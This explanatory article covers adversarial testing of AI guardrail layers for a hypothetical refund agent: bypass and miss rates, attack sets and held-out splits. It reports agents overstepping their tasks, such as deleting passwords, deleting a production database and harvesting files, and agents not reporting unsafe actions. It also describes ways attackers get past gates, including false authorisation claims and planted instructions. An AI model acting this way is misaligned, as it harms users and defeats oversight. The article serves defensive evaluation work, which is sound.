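# Adversarial evaluation of guardrail layers: measuring how often they fail

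## What a guardrail layer is and what it would mean for it to hold

A guardrail layer is any component outside an AI model's own judgement that can block a request, an answer or an action. Developers put such layers around language models because training alone does not make a model refuse everything it should. Failures can do more harm now that developers have turned models into agents, programs that use a language model and tools to send email, change files or move money. Adversarial evaluation of guardrail layers means attacking a guarded system under recorded conditions and counting how often a forbidden outcome occurs.

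A hypothetical retailer lets an agent handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and proposes a payment, which a second model approves or blocks. Whatever the two models decide, a hard rule refuses any payment above $500 or to an account not on file. This design is ordinary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* illustrates layered guardrails with a diagram of a refund agent whose user demands $1,000, and Amazon Web Services teaches its rule language with a refund tool that has a $500 limit.

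The retailer also needs a safety floor, the set of outcomes that the system must never allow. Here there are three: the agent pays out more than $500, pays an account not on file, or pays a refund that the customer is not owed. The hard rule covers only the first two. It allows a $300 refund to a customer's own card for a parcel that arrived in perfect order, so only the two models can block that refund.

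### From the model's refusals to the hard rule

The main model's own refusals come from its training and from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The retailer might use it to instruct the agent never to refund an order twice. That helps, but it depends on the same model that might go wrong to follow the instruction. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. She counts a single model as a single layer of defence, however well its developers have trained or instructed it.

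A gate is a guardrail layer in which a model decides whether something may pass. An input gate reads the customer's message before the main model acts on it, an output gate checks the reply before the customer receives it, and an action gate checks a tool call before it runs. OpenAI's guide lists several input and output gates, including a classifier for off-topic questions, another for attempts to manipulate the agent, and a filter for personal data in replies. For actions, it advises rating each tool by how reversible its effects are, what permissions it needs and how much money it can move, then using the rating to trigger a further check or a human decision.

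The action gate matters most for the refund desk, and its timing matters too. By default, OpenAI's software kit runs guardrails at the same time as the agent and interrupts it if a check fails. This saves time on a text reply, but a payment check has to finish before the money is sent.

Last come the deterministic backstops, fixed rules or technical limits that give the same answer to the same input. The $500 limit is a cap. The list of accounts on file is an allowlist, which admits only what is on it. A permission rule might let only one named employee's agent use the refund tool at all, and a sandbox confines a program to certain files and network connections. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules with a memory, which keep a running total under a budget or block an action after a set number of uses in one session. (Some backstops sit at the front: a limit on message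 length is as deterministic as a payment cap.)

A stop after repeated denials also belongs here. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that halts and hands over to a human after three denials in a row or twenty in total. The counting is deterministic, but it counts a gate's verdicts, so an attack the gate never flags does not add to the count. Similarly, one of AWS's fixed rules may take a model's safety score as input, in which case errors in the score carry over to the rule's result.

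### Failing by degrees and failing outright

A gate can err on any input. It has learned from examples what a suspicious payment looks like, and at any threshold its developers choose, it will classify some harmful payments as safe and some honest ones as suspicious. A change of wording can change the result. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that engineers should not expect to fix this as they largely fixed SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database. Databases have a boundary between commands and data, and the fix was to enforce it. A language model has no such boundary inside it, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. The post concludes that some risk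 will remain, and that designers should put more weight on safeguards that do not depend on a language model.

The developer Simon Willison drew the same conclusion in March 2026, preferring a sandbox to any protection that relies on AI. He is right about repeatability, since a backstop that blocks a $900 refund today will block it tomorrow, however the request is worded. But backstops still fail when the rule is wrong or incomplete, or when the action never reaches them.

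AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a small example of a rule that differs from its intent. The stated requirement is that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but the code beneath it permits only amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500 every time. This error would inconvenience a customer without costing the company money. With the opposite error, the rule would pay out a refund it should refuse, every time one was requested.

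Incompleteness is harder to spot because the rule works as written. The retailer's cap applies to each payment, so it doesn't stop ten payments of $400 unless someone adds a running total. AWS's rule language reduces part of this problem by denying any action that no rule permits and by letting prohibitions override permissions. Cases the developers forgot are therefore refused, but default denial doesn't protect against a permission that is too broad.

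AWS's rules apply to every tool call that passes through its gateway, a checkpoint outside the agent's own code. If the retailer's agent also held a password for the payment provider's website, the rules would not apply to payments it made there. Baracaldo therefore asks for enforcement points that an agent cannot bypass. Harmful actions can also bypass a gate, and the gate's coverage is the share of them that reach it.

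Backstops alone are not enough, because no fixed rule can recognise that a customer is not owed a $300 refund when the evidence is a photograph of a broken vase and a sad story. Baracaldo argues more generally that policies with fuzzy definitions need a model to enforce them, while policies with exact definitions should not depend on one. Most real systems have both kinds of policy.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and overreach

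A harmful payment can start in three ways, and they differ in who, if anyone, is attacking. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as a direct attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output; at the refund desk, a customer tries to talk the agent into paying. In prompt injection a third party plants text in something that the system reads, such as a web page or an attached receipt, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. The user is often the victim. (NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, since it also uses the broader term for some attacks by users.)

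Overreach is when an agent does more than anyone asked, usually to finish the job, without an attacker being involved. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Overeager Coding Agents* with about 7,500 runs of four coding agents on 500 harmless tasks, with no permission gate in operation. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production passwords. A run counts as overeager if the agent does something the user didn't authorise, such as deleting the passwords. Three of the agents were overeager in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent and the model inside it. The fourth, which tends to ask before it continues, was overeager in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs.

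Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had an overeager rate of 0.0% when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised, and 17.1% on otherwise identical tasks without that passage. Real users seldom write such passages, so a test that includes them will underestimate how often the agent is overeager in practice.

Ordinary errors make overreach much more common. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) simulated missing files, refused permissions and broken web pages, and found unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity in 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%). In half of those runs, the agent did not report the behaviour to the user. During an early trial, an agent that could not find one text file on a researcher's website collected every text file from that researcher's public code. One file contained test questions about bioweapons; the AI provider blocked the account, and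 the matter ended up with campus security. The 64.9% rate covers only runs that hit one of seven chosen obstacles, and a language model graded them, so it does not estimate how often agents behave unsafely in general. It does suggest testing what the refund agent does when the order database is down and the customer is waiting.

In its account of its coding agent, Anthropic further divides the unprompted cases into overeagerness, honest mistakes and a model with aims of its own, and notes that the defence in every case is to block the action. The measurement differs, however, because one counts attempts for attacks and ordinary tasks for overreach.

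Attacks are either static, meaning they are fixed before the test, or adaptive, meaning the attacker changes them in response to how the defence behaves.

### The basic rates

Suppose the retailer runs a test with 1,000 attack attempts and 2,000 honest refund requests. Each honest request is for money the customer is owed and is within the hard rule. These figures are invented.

| Stage | Attack attempts | Honest requests |
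|---|---:|---:|
| Sent to the agent | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Agent proposes the payment | 200 | 2,000 |
| Gate approves it | 20 | 1,960 |
| Hard rule allows it and the money leaves | 5 | 1,960 |

The miss rate, often called the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that a gate lets through. Here it is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The false alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the gate blocks. Here it is 40 out of 2,000, or 2%. A stricter gate misses fewer harmful items but blocks more honest customers. With 10,000 honest refund requests a day, a 2% false alarm rate blocks 200 of them.

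A bypass is an attempt that passes every layer and ends in a forbidden outcome. The bypass rate is the share of attempts, drawn from a stated population of attacks, that are bypasses. Here it is 5 out of 1,000, or 0.5%. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, draws much the same distinction between the rate at which attacks pass the guardrail and the rate at which they succeed. An attack succeeds only if the guardrail allows it and the main model produces the harm.

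The hard rule worked perfectly, so all five bypasses of the safety floor in the table must be refunds of $500 or less, to accounts on file, that nobody owed.

"The gate stops 90% of harmful payments" and "the system stops 99.5% of attacks" are results from the same test with different denominators. The mix of attacks matters as much as the denominator. If every attacker had asked for a small refund to a registered card, the hard rule would have stopped none of the 20 payments that the gate approved, and the bypass rate would have been 2% with no change to any component. The retailer also can't safely apply a miss rate from some other test to this gate. NIST warns that a model used as a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors, and the 200 proposals that reach the gate are the ones that have already fooled a model.

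A retailer that believes its system is safe because "we have a filter and a hard limit" is relying on a list of guardrails. The statement is true whether the retailer loses money on 5 attempts in 1,000 or on 500. It specifies no attacks and no failure count, so no test result could contradict it.

A bypass rate could replace it if reported with the number of bypasses and attempts, a description of the population of attacks, the attackers' attempt budget (the tries, hours or dollars they may spend), and a margin of error. A gate holds if this rate stays below a figure chosen in advance. The hard rule must meet a stricter standard, since a single payment of $501 shows that the rule is wrong or that something went around it.

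Published claims have begun to take this form. In August 2026 Willison quoted Anthropic's report that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts, built on 72 scenarios, had succeeded against its newest models in a coding agent with a gate. He wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved. Because the report gives a count, a doubter can at least ask how the testers chose the 72 scenarios and whether the attackers could adapt. The count should also be dated, because NIST cautions that an evaluation captures one moment and may understate what attackers with more time, money or luck would find.

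## Turning the belief into a claim a test can refute

The retailer's belief that its refund agent is safe becomes testable once someone writes down, before the test, which result would prove it wrong. This is the first of five steps in the British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The institute advises developers to rewrite a rule for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyber attacks, as a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The requirement is about the system rather than the user's conduct, so a user who gets past the safeguards shows that it is not met. The institute also wants developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming.

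### What the claim has to pin down

The forbidden outcome should be an event that someone can check. For the refund agent, it is money leaving the retailer's account for a refund it does not owe. If the agent promises such a refund but never sends it, the customer will be unhappy, but this does not count as a bypass. Payments that break the hard rule need a separate claim with a tolerance of zero.

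The claim needs to describe the attacker in as much detail as the outcome. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, has settings for what attackers know, which parts of the system they can reach and how many tries they get. A black-box attacker sees only the system's replies, a gray-box attacker knows roughly how the parts fit together, and a white-box attacker can read the prompts and the conversation history. The retailer might assume the attacker is a customer who can write messages and attach receipts, and who knows that a gate exists but cannot read its instructions. The claim would then not cover attacks by a dishonest employee.

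An attempt budget can also include money and skill. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) define their attacker as a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. They want the testers to be more competent than the novice and to have at least as many resources, so that the test is more likely to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it.

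An attacker's training can matter more than the number of tries it gets. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios with an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, allowing 200 tries per scenario. The attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. A stronger Gray Swan attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same scenarios with the same number of tries. Both attackers had practised on the test scenarios, which real attackers usually cannot do, and Anthropic calls the stronger test "highly permissive". Either percentage would be misleading without a description of the attacker.

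The claim should also specify the exact system version. Anthropic first reported a rate of 0.56% for Opus 5, and later reported 2.68% on what appears to be the same test. In the later run, a safety classifier could pass requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of all requests that got a valid response. The attacker probably had not improved, because Claude Sonnet 5, which passed no requests on, scored about 0.3% both times. The retailer should record the models, prompts, gate thresholds, tools and fallback rules, and treat a change to any of them as a new system.

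The claim also has to describe the population of attacks, meaning the kinds of attack and how much each kind counts towards the total. It has to define what counts as one attempt, too. If a customer sends ten messages in one conversation and gets a wrongful refund after the tenth, the test has recorded one bypass in one attempt if it counts conversations, or one in ten if it counts messages. The retailer counts conversations, so it also has to count conversations when it estimates the number of attempts per year.

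Finally, the claim needs a maximum tolerated failure rate and a confidence level. At 95% confidence, a system whose true failure rate is above that maximum would pass the test at most one time in twenty. A lower maximum requires a test with more attempts.

### Several quantities called "attack success rate"

Researchers use the phrase for different measurements, whose values for the same system differ by a factor of ten or more. Five quantities matter to the retailer, though some of them aren't usually called that.

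| Quantity | Question | Use at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Bypasses per attempt | How often does a single try succeed? | Forecasting a year's losses |
| Chance that a given target falls within *k* tries | Does persistence pay? | Deciding when to lock an account |
| Rate for the worst attack family | What if everyone copies the best method? | Deciding what to fix first |
| Effort to the first bypass | What must an attacker spend? | Judging whether a $300 refund is worth the trouble |
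| Misses in ordinary traffic | How much harm gets through in normal use? | Checking the forecast after release |

If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a 1% chance per try becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 tries, although no single try has become more effective.

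The formula can mislead because real targets differ in difficulty. At a success rate of 2.68% per attempt, it predicts that about 99.6% of scenarios would be breached within 200 attempts, which is practically all of them. In Anthropic's test, 27 of the 40 scenarios were breached. The successes were concentrated on the weaker scenarios, so a tester has to measure both the success rate per attempt and the share of targets breached.

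An average success rate across attacks can hide a method that works well. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran nine variants of one attack against an older open model. The average variant succeeded on 39.7% of harmful requests and the best on 69%. For 88% of requests, at least one of the three variants allowed the most rounds succeeded. The average is the least useful of these figures for a retailer whose attackers share tips online, because people will copy the variant that works and switch to another when it fails.

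Most success rates also ignore effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the usual formula counts an attack that works on the first query the same as one that uses up its whole budget. It proposes a score that falls as an attack takes more steps. That helps in ranking attacks, but because the score combines success and effort, the retailer can't tell from it whether attackers succeed rarely or slowly. Clymer and colleagues instead plot the number of harmful requests each tester gets answered against the hours spent evading the safeguards. When no tester succeeds, the result is a lower limit on the time needed, such as "more than 40 hours".

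Misses in ordinary traffic come from a different population than misses in adversarial tests. Much of the harm there may come from overreach or honest error, and any attackers may be less skilled than hired testers. A low miss rate in normal use therefore doesn't rule out a high one against a determined attacker.

### Why two reported rates often cannot be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that both rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. The second is that each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. They give a parallel from medicine, where nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

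Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that its attack succeeded on 89% of requests against one model, while a rival attack succeeded on 31%. The new attack drew 392 responses to each request and counted a success if the best of them passed, but the rival drew only one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the two percentages can't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the unaltered requests from another study to a related model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers unusually varied. With no attack method, 83% of the requests succeeded.

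Changing the number of tries can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that had led another by 32 percentage points fell 50 points behind when both were limited to five responses per request. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

Validity can fail even when the quantities match. One widely used set of 160 requests labelled "harmful" includes ten about political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues checked these ten against the policy they supposedly broke and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly acceptable requests. A model that answers the acceptable ones has done nothing wrong, but its answers still raise the measured attack success rate.

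The judge, the person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded, can also distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail on exactly half of all attacks, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The systems score 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Nguyen and colleagues found a far larger gap on real data. One group of attacks scored 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model graded the content of the answers.

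Even when two evaluations use the same name for a metric, they may measure different things. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests guardrails for AI systems that act through a body, uses "bypass rate" for the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never steps in. At the refund desk, that would be closer to a miss rate. The benchmark separately reports the share that ends in actual harm.

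A retailer choosing between two vendors' gates therefore learns little from the rates the vendors advertise. To compare them, it would have to run both gates in its own system, against the same attacks with the same budget, and check the judge's errors on each.

### Deriving the tolerated rate

The firm should base the tolerated rate on the harm it can accept. Suppose the retailer expects 10,000 hostile attempts a year and will accept at most 10 wrongful payments. The bypass rate must then be below 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Because the hard rule caps each payment at $500, ten wrongful payments would cost at most $5,000. The system in the earlier example, with 5 bypasses in 1,000 attempts, would make about 50 wrongful payments a year and clearly fail.

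This calculation is a small version of one by Clymer and colleagues. They multiply the expected number of attempts a year by the damage from each success and by the chance of success, averaged over how long attackers persist. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without the AI system. The retailer could make a similar subtraction, since its human clerks also paid some wrongful refunds.

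The 0.1% limit controls the average, but any given year can be worse. If attempts succeed independently at exactly 0.1%, the firm will make more than ten wrongful payments in about 42% of years. To stay at ten or fewer in 95% of years, it needs a success rate of about 0.06% or lower.

The figure of 10,000 is much more uncertain. The retailer would struggle to check it by counting blocked requests, because the gate also wrongly blocks 200 honest requests a day, or 73,000 a year, and the hostile ones would be hard to find among them. The count would also miss the attacks that succeeded. The estimate could quite possibly be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

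| Hostile attempts a year | Bypass rate must be below | Wrongful payments a year at 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The number of attempts also depends on how often they succeed. Attackers who get paid come back and tell their friends, while a gate that blocks them may send them elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of independent attempts, but they admit that some of their assumptions are false and call their calculation a "toy model". The retailer can set its limit for the highest volume it thinks plausible, or write the volume into the claim, so that the 0.1% limit no longer applies if hostile attempts exceed 10,000 a year.

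The failure rate also depends on the mix of attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by users and 3.77% of attacks hidden in material such as emails and web pages. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and do not give the probability of a breach in a live product. If the refund agent had the same rates, 10,000 direct attacks would produce 5 wrongful payments and 10,000 hidden ones would produce 377. The agent would exceed the 0.1% limit if more than about 1.3% of attacks were hidden, and a retailer that accepts receipts as attachments can't assume the share is that small.

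### A limit on false alarms

A gate that blocks every payment would pass any test of its miss rate, but the retailer could not pay any refunds. The claim therefore needs an upper limit on false alarms, which the retailer can also derive from their consequences. If 10,000 honest requests arrive each day and staff can review 100 blocked ones, the limit is 1%, and the gate in the earlier example fails because its rate is 2%.

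Anthropic tests its coding agent on both 61 malicious requests that the model should refuse and 61 sensitive but permitted ones that it should help with. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both refused 90.7% of the malicious requests. Mythos 5 succeeded on 99.0% of the permitted requests and Sonnet 5 on 96.9%, a difference that a test of refusals alone would have missed.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per task. *MobileGrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for agents that operate phone apps, counts a harmless task as a false alarm if the guardrail blocks it at least once, however many steps it has. If a gate wrongly blocks 2% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless ten-step tasks. The benchmark for embodied agents also measures how many safe tasks the guarded agent completes, because a customer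 cares whether the refund arrives, regardless of the gate's error rate.

Both limits have to apply to the same gate at the same threshold. Otherwise a vendor could measure misses at a strict setting and false alarms at a lenient one, then advertise a pair of rates that the gate can't achieve at any single setting.

### Fixing the pass rule in advance

A test always produces more than one number that a firm could report. Maple and colleagues' results could be summarized as 39.7%, 69% or 88%, and a firm that chooses after seeing such results will be tempted to report the lowest. It may also find reasons to discard an awkward attack family as unrealistic, or to reclassify a borderline payment as a goodwill gesture. Some of these decisions may be right, but nobody can tell which ones the firm would have made if the result had been good.

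Repeating the test until the system passes is a less obvious way to cheat, and people can do it without meaning to. If a system just above the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. The pass rule should therefore specify the number of attempts, how to treat crashed runs and unclear cases, and when a retest is allowed. A retest needs new attacks if the developers have patched the system against the old ones. The rule should also specify what happens after a failure. For example, Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer does not deploy a system whose estimated risk is above the threshold.

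The retailer's full claim has two parts. The first is that fewer than 0.1% of conversations drawn from the agreed set of attacks will end in a refund that the firm does not owe. This applies to attacks on the recorded version of the refund agent by customers who have ordinary accounts, cannot see the gate's instructions and get up to 20 conversations each. The second is that the same version blocks no more than 1% of honest requests. The retailer releases this version only if the test supports both parts with 95% confidence, and it reviews the limits if it expects more than 10,000 hostile conversations a year.

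## Building the set of attacks

The retailer's claim is about conversations drawn from an agreed set of attacks, so the measured failure rate depends on which attacks its testers include. If they leave out the lies that customers tell, the agent can pass the test and still lose money to those lies. To build the set, the testers start from the forbidden outcomes, write specific goals for each, list the ways an attacker might pursue each goal, and pair each attack with a harmless counterpart.

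### From forbidden outcomes to attacks

Payments that break the hard rule need their own tests. The remaining category, refunds the firm does not owe, is too general to attack, so the testers write five goals: a refund for goods that arrived in perfect condition, a second refund for the same order, a refund after the return deadline, a refund for goods the customer never sent back, and a refund larger than the price paid. They also write down the facts of the order for each scenario, so they know before the conversation starts whether the firm owes the money.

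*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises writing the list of things to test and the scoring rules before testing begins. All three work for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing. Their set has 1,849 prompts written by people, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Graders judge what each prompt asks for before they read the answer, because knowing how the model responded can make a request seem more or less malicious than it is.

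The testers then arrange the attacks in a grid of goals against attack families, and the empty cells show what the set leaves out. Attacks in a family rely on the same idea, so one attack's success helps predict whether the others will succeed. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) builds such a grid for the whole field from 932 research papers, with four rows for what the attacker wants and six columns for the kind of defence the attack gets around. Three major public benchmarks together cover at most six of the 24 cells. One of the empty cells is the main worry for the refund desk, persuading an agent to misuse a tool it legitimately has. Three more public benchmarks did not fill that cell, though private test suites might.

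The grid is also a good way to store results. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a testing tool that reports a success rate for each combination of harm and attack. The paper also lists what to keep for every attempt: the original prompt, the altered version, the system's response and the judge's verdict. If the result in a cell is surprising, the retailer can read these records to see what happened.

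### Harmless twins

A harmless twin is a legitimate request that closely resembles an attack. Without twins, a gate can score well by blocking anything that looks suspicious. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) tested one published detector that caught every attack but also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts. Easy harmless examples can hide this fault. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026), a guard combined with a list of fixed patterns wrongly flagged 5.9% of ordinary harmless items, but 58.6% of harmless forms, FAQs and chat logs that shared some surface features with the attacks.

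Pairing attacks with harmless counterparts is established practice, and *Membrane* (2026) cites two benchmarks of excessive refusal and one of harmful agent tasks that do so. The simplest way to make a pair is to change one thing. For most of its 60 pairs, *RuntimeTickets* (2026) creates the attack by inserting a malicious instruction into a file of instructions for an agent, and uses the original file as the harmless counterpart. When both parts of a pair have to be written from scratch, people need to check them. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) accepts a pair only if both requests share a topic and a similar framing but ask for different actions, and its researchers reviewed every candidate by hand.

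Even careful pairs of harmful and harmless requests can contain clues that have nothing to do with harm, such as length or single words. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) kept the average lengths in a set of medical requests nearly equal, at 123.5 characters for harmful requests and 123.8 for harmless ones. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) counted which words appeared on only one side of a pair in its dataset. "Own" appeared only on the harmless side in 14,815 more pairs than it appeared only on the harmful side, so a classifier could gain some accuracy from that word alone. A separate check of the labels raised doubts about 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear.

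An attack and its harmless twin are hardest to tell apart when they differ only in the facts behind the message. Suppose a customer asks for $300 for a coat returned last week. In the attack, the order record shows that the retailer has already paid. In the twin, it shows that the coat has reached the warehouse and the retailer hasn't paid yet. The two messages are identical, so a gate that reads only the message cannot tell them apart. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that when a harmful and a harmless agent action are the same string of text, no rule that looks only at the text can separate them. A gate that fails on such a pair may need access to the order record more than further training.

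### What each source over- and under-represents

Testers can collect attacks from several places, each with its own bias.

| Source | Over-represents | Under-represents |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Well-known attacks on chatbots | Attacks on this agent's tools and refund rules |
| Bug-bounty submissions | New methods that earn a reward | Ordinary methods that someone has already reported |
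| Expert red teams | Attacks that specialists expect to work | Clumsy lies and sheer repetition |
| Incident logs | Attacks that somebody noticed | Attacks that succeeded quietly |
| Real attackers' logs | Careless attackers | Attackers who cover their tracks |
| Model-generated variants | Rewordings of known attacks | New ideas |

Public benchmarks are cheap, and their results are easier to compare because other people have used them. But *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) argues that the usual collections depend on old, repetitive templates that many defences already detect. It also warns that prompts from hacking competitions are written to solve puzzles, such as making a model print a set phrase, rather than to cause real harm. Bug bounties probably have a similar bias, since they usually pay for new findings and not for repeats of common attacks,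 such as a customer lying about a parcel.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, but they might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to check this.

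Incident logs better reflect what attackers do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts a year of Anthropic's misuse investigations by the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a database of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques. The retailer's equivalent is its record of refund disputes from the years when human clerks made the decisions. Those disputes include real frauds, but people defrauding a clerk had no reason to hide instructions for a language model in a receipt.

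When a cell of the grid has few attacks, a language model can add hundreds of rewordings in an afternoon, but the number of prompts then overstates their variety. For example, 3,433 of the 5,441 prompts in Akhi's dataset combine just 12 task templates with 48 short documents and an inserted instruction.

### What real attackers typed

In August 2026 Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompts and other files from attackers who had used AI models. The attackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, an attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. Claims to own the target system were among the most common, and they often worked without proof.

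In one case, a model objected that a bulk mailing would reach people who had never signed up for the service. The operator replied that the recipients were former users, which Talos considers untrue, and the model withdrew its objection. A customer could try the same tactic on the refund desk by claiming that a manager has already approved the payment.

A test set modelled on the research literature would contain very few such customers. Iyer and colleagues' catalogue has 507 types of attack, of which 132 disguise the text to get past a filter and four persuade an agent to misuse its tools. In a set with the same proportions, about 26% of the attacks would use disguised text and less than 1% would try to persuade the agent to pay. A gate could block every disguised message and score very well, but still approve a refund whenever a customer mentions a manager.

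Talos gives no counts, so the retailer can't use its analysis to estimate what share of attacks to expect from each family. People who leave their logs on the open internet may also be less skilled than other attackers, though some did use more elaborate methods, such as dividing a job among many sessions. Still, the finding is a good reason to put plain lies in the set before more elaborate attacks.

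The same material also includes similar claims from honest people. One user had set up a project for a real bug-bounty programme, with a list of the systems researchers were allowed to test. In other cases Talos could not tell whether a claim of authorisation was true. Records like these are a source of realistic twins, and the retailer can find its own in the records of customers whose refunds a manager really did approve.

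### Splitting by family

The builders of a gate need attacks to practise on, and the testers need a held-out set that the builders have neither seen nor tuned against. Splitting the attacks at random puts near-copies in both sets, so a gate can pass the test because it was tuned on almost the same attacks.

Akhi measured the effect with one type of classifier. On a random split, the classifier was 100% accurate, but 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When Akhi kept three attack types out of training and tested mostly on those, accuracy fell to 75.5%. Labeling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0% on that test. Adding 24 examples from two of the missing types to the training set then raised accuracy on a related subset from 66.7% to 96.5%. A small leak from the held-out set can therefore make a classifier appear to generalize to new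 attack types.

Separating the attacks by dataset helps but may not go far enough. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 public datasets and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. The main classifier's AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Some datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so the classifier could learn to recognise the source instead of the attack.

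Two of Fomin's datasets consisted of plainly harmful requests. Accuracy on the pair averaged 71.1% when one was held out and the other stayed in training, but only 44.6% when both were held out. The same change shifted accuracy by only about one percentage point for jailbreaks and for prompt injection. Similar attacks can therefore leak across datasets, so testers should group attacks by idea, regardless of source.

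That requires cleaning up the attack labels first. Iyer and colleagues found one attack under 29 different names in 376 papers, so a split by name could put the same attack on both sides. Families can also be too broad. One category in their catalogue contained 126 distinct attacks. The retailer could group two attacks together if a fix for one would probably stop the other.

Testers also have to remove near-duplicates, including rewordings that share few words. Fomin searched for them by comparing numerical representations of the text, and found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes another evaluation that removes duplicates across datasets before holding out whole datasets. Each attack, its twin, and any receipt or order record they share should stay on the same side of the split.

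An attack family that is missing from one gate's training data may be included in another's. On Akhi's held-out test, a detector from ProtectAI scored 93.6% and caught all 300 attacks of a type that Akhi's own classifier mostly missed. Akhi suggests that ProtectAI's training data covered more attack types. A retailer that buys its gate usually can't inspect the vendor's training data, so it should write some attacks of its own.

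### Public prompts and new ones

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts, 935 harmful and 510 harmless. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Young ran each prompt through each guard once. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. On the new prompts, it ranked fifth of the nine guards for which Young gives both figures.

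The public and new prompts have different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts, which distorts the comparison. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. A guard that blocks almost nothing therefore gets many public prompts right without detecting any harm. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts overall, and its accuracy fell by 26 points from public to new prompts. Young's figures imply that its drop on harmful prompts alone was only about 3 points. For Qwen3Guard-8B, that drop is still about 60 points.

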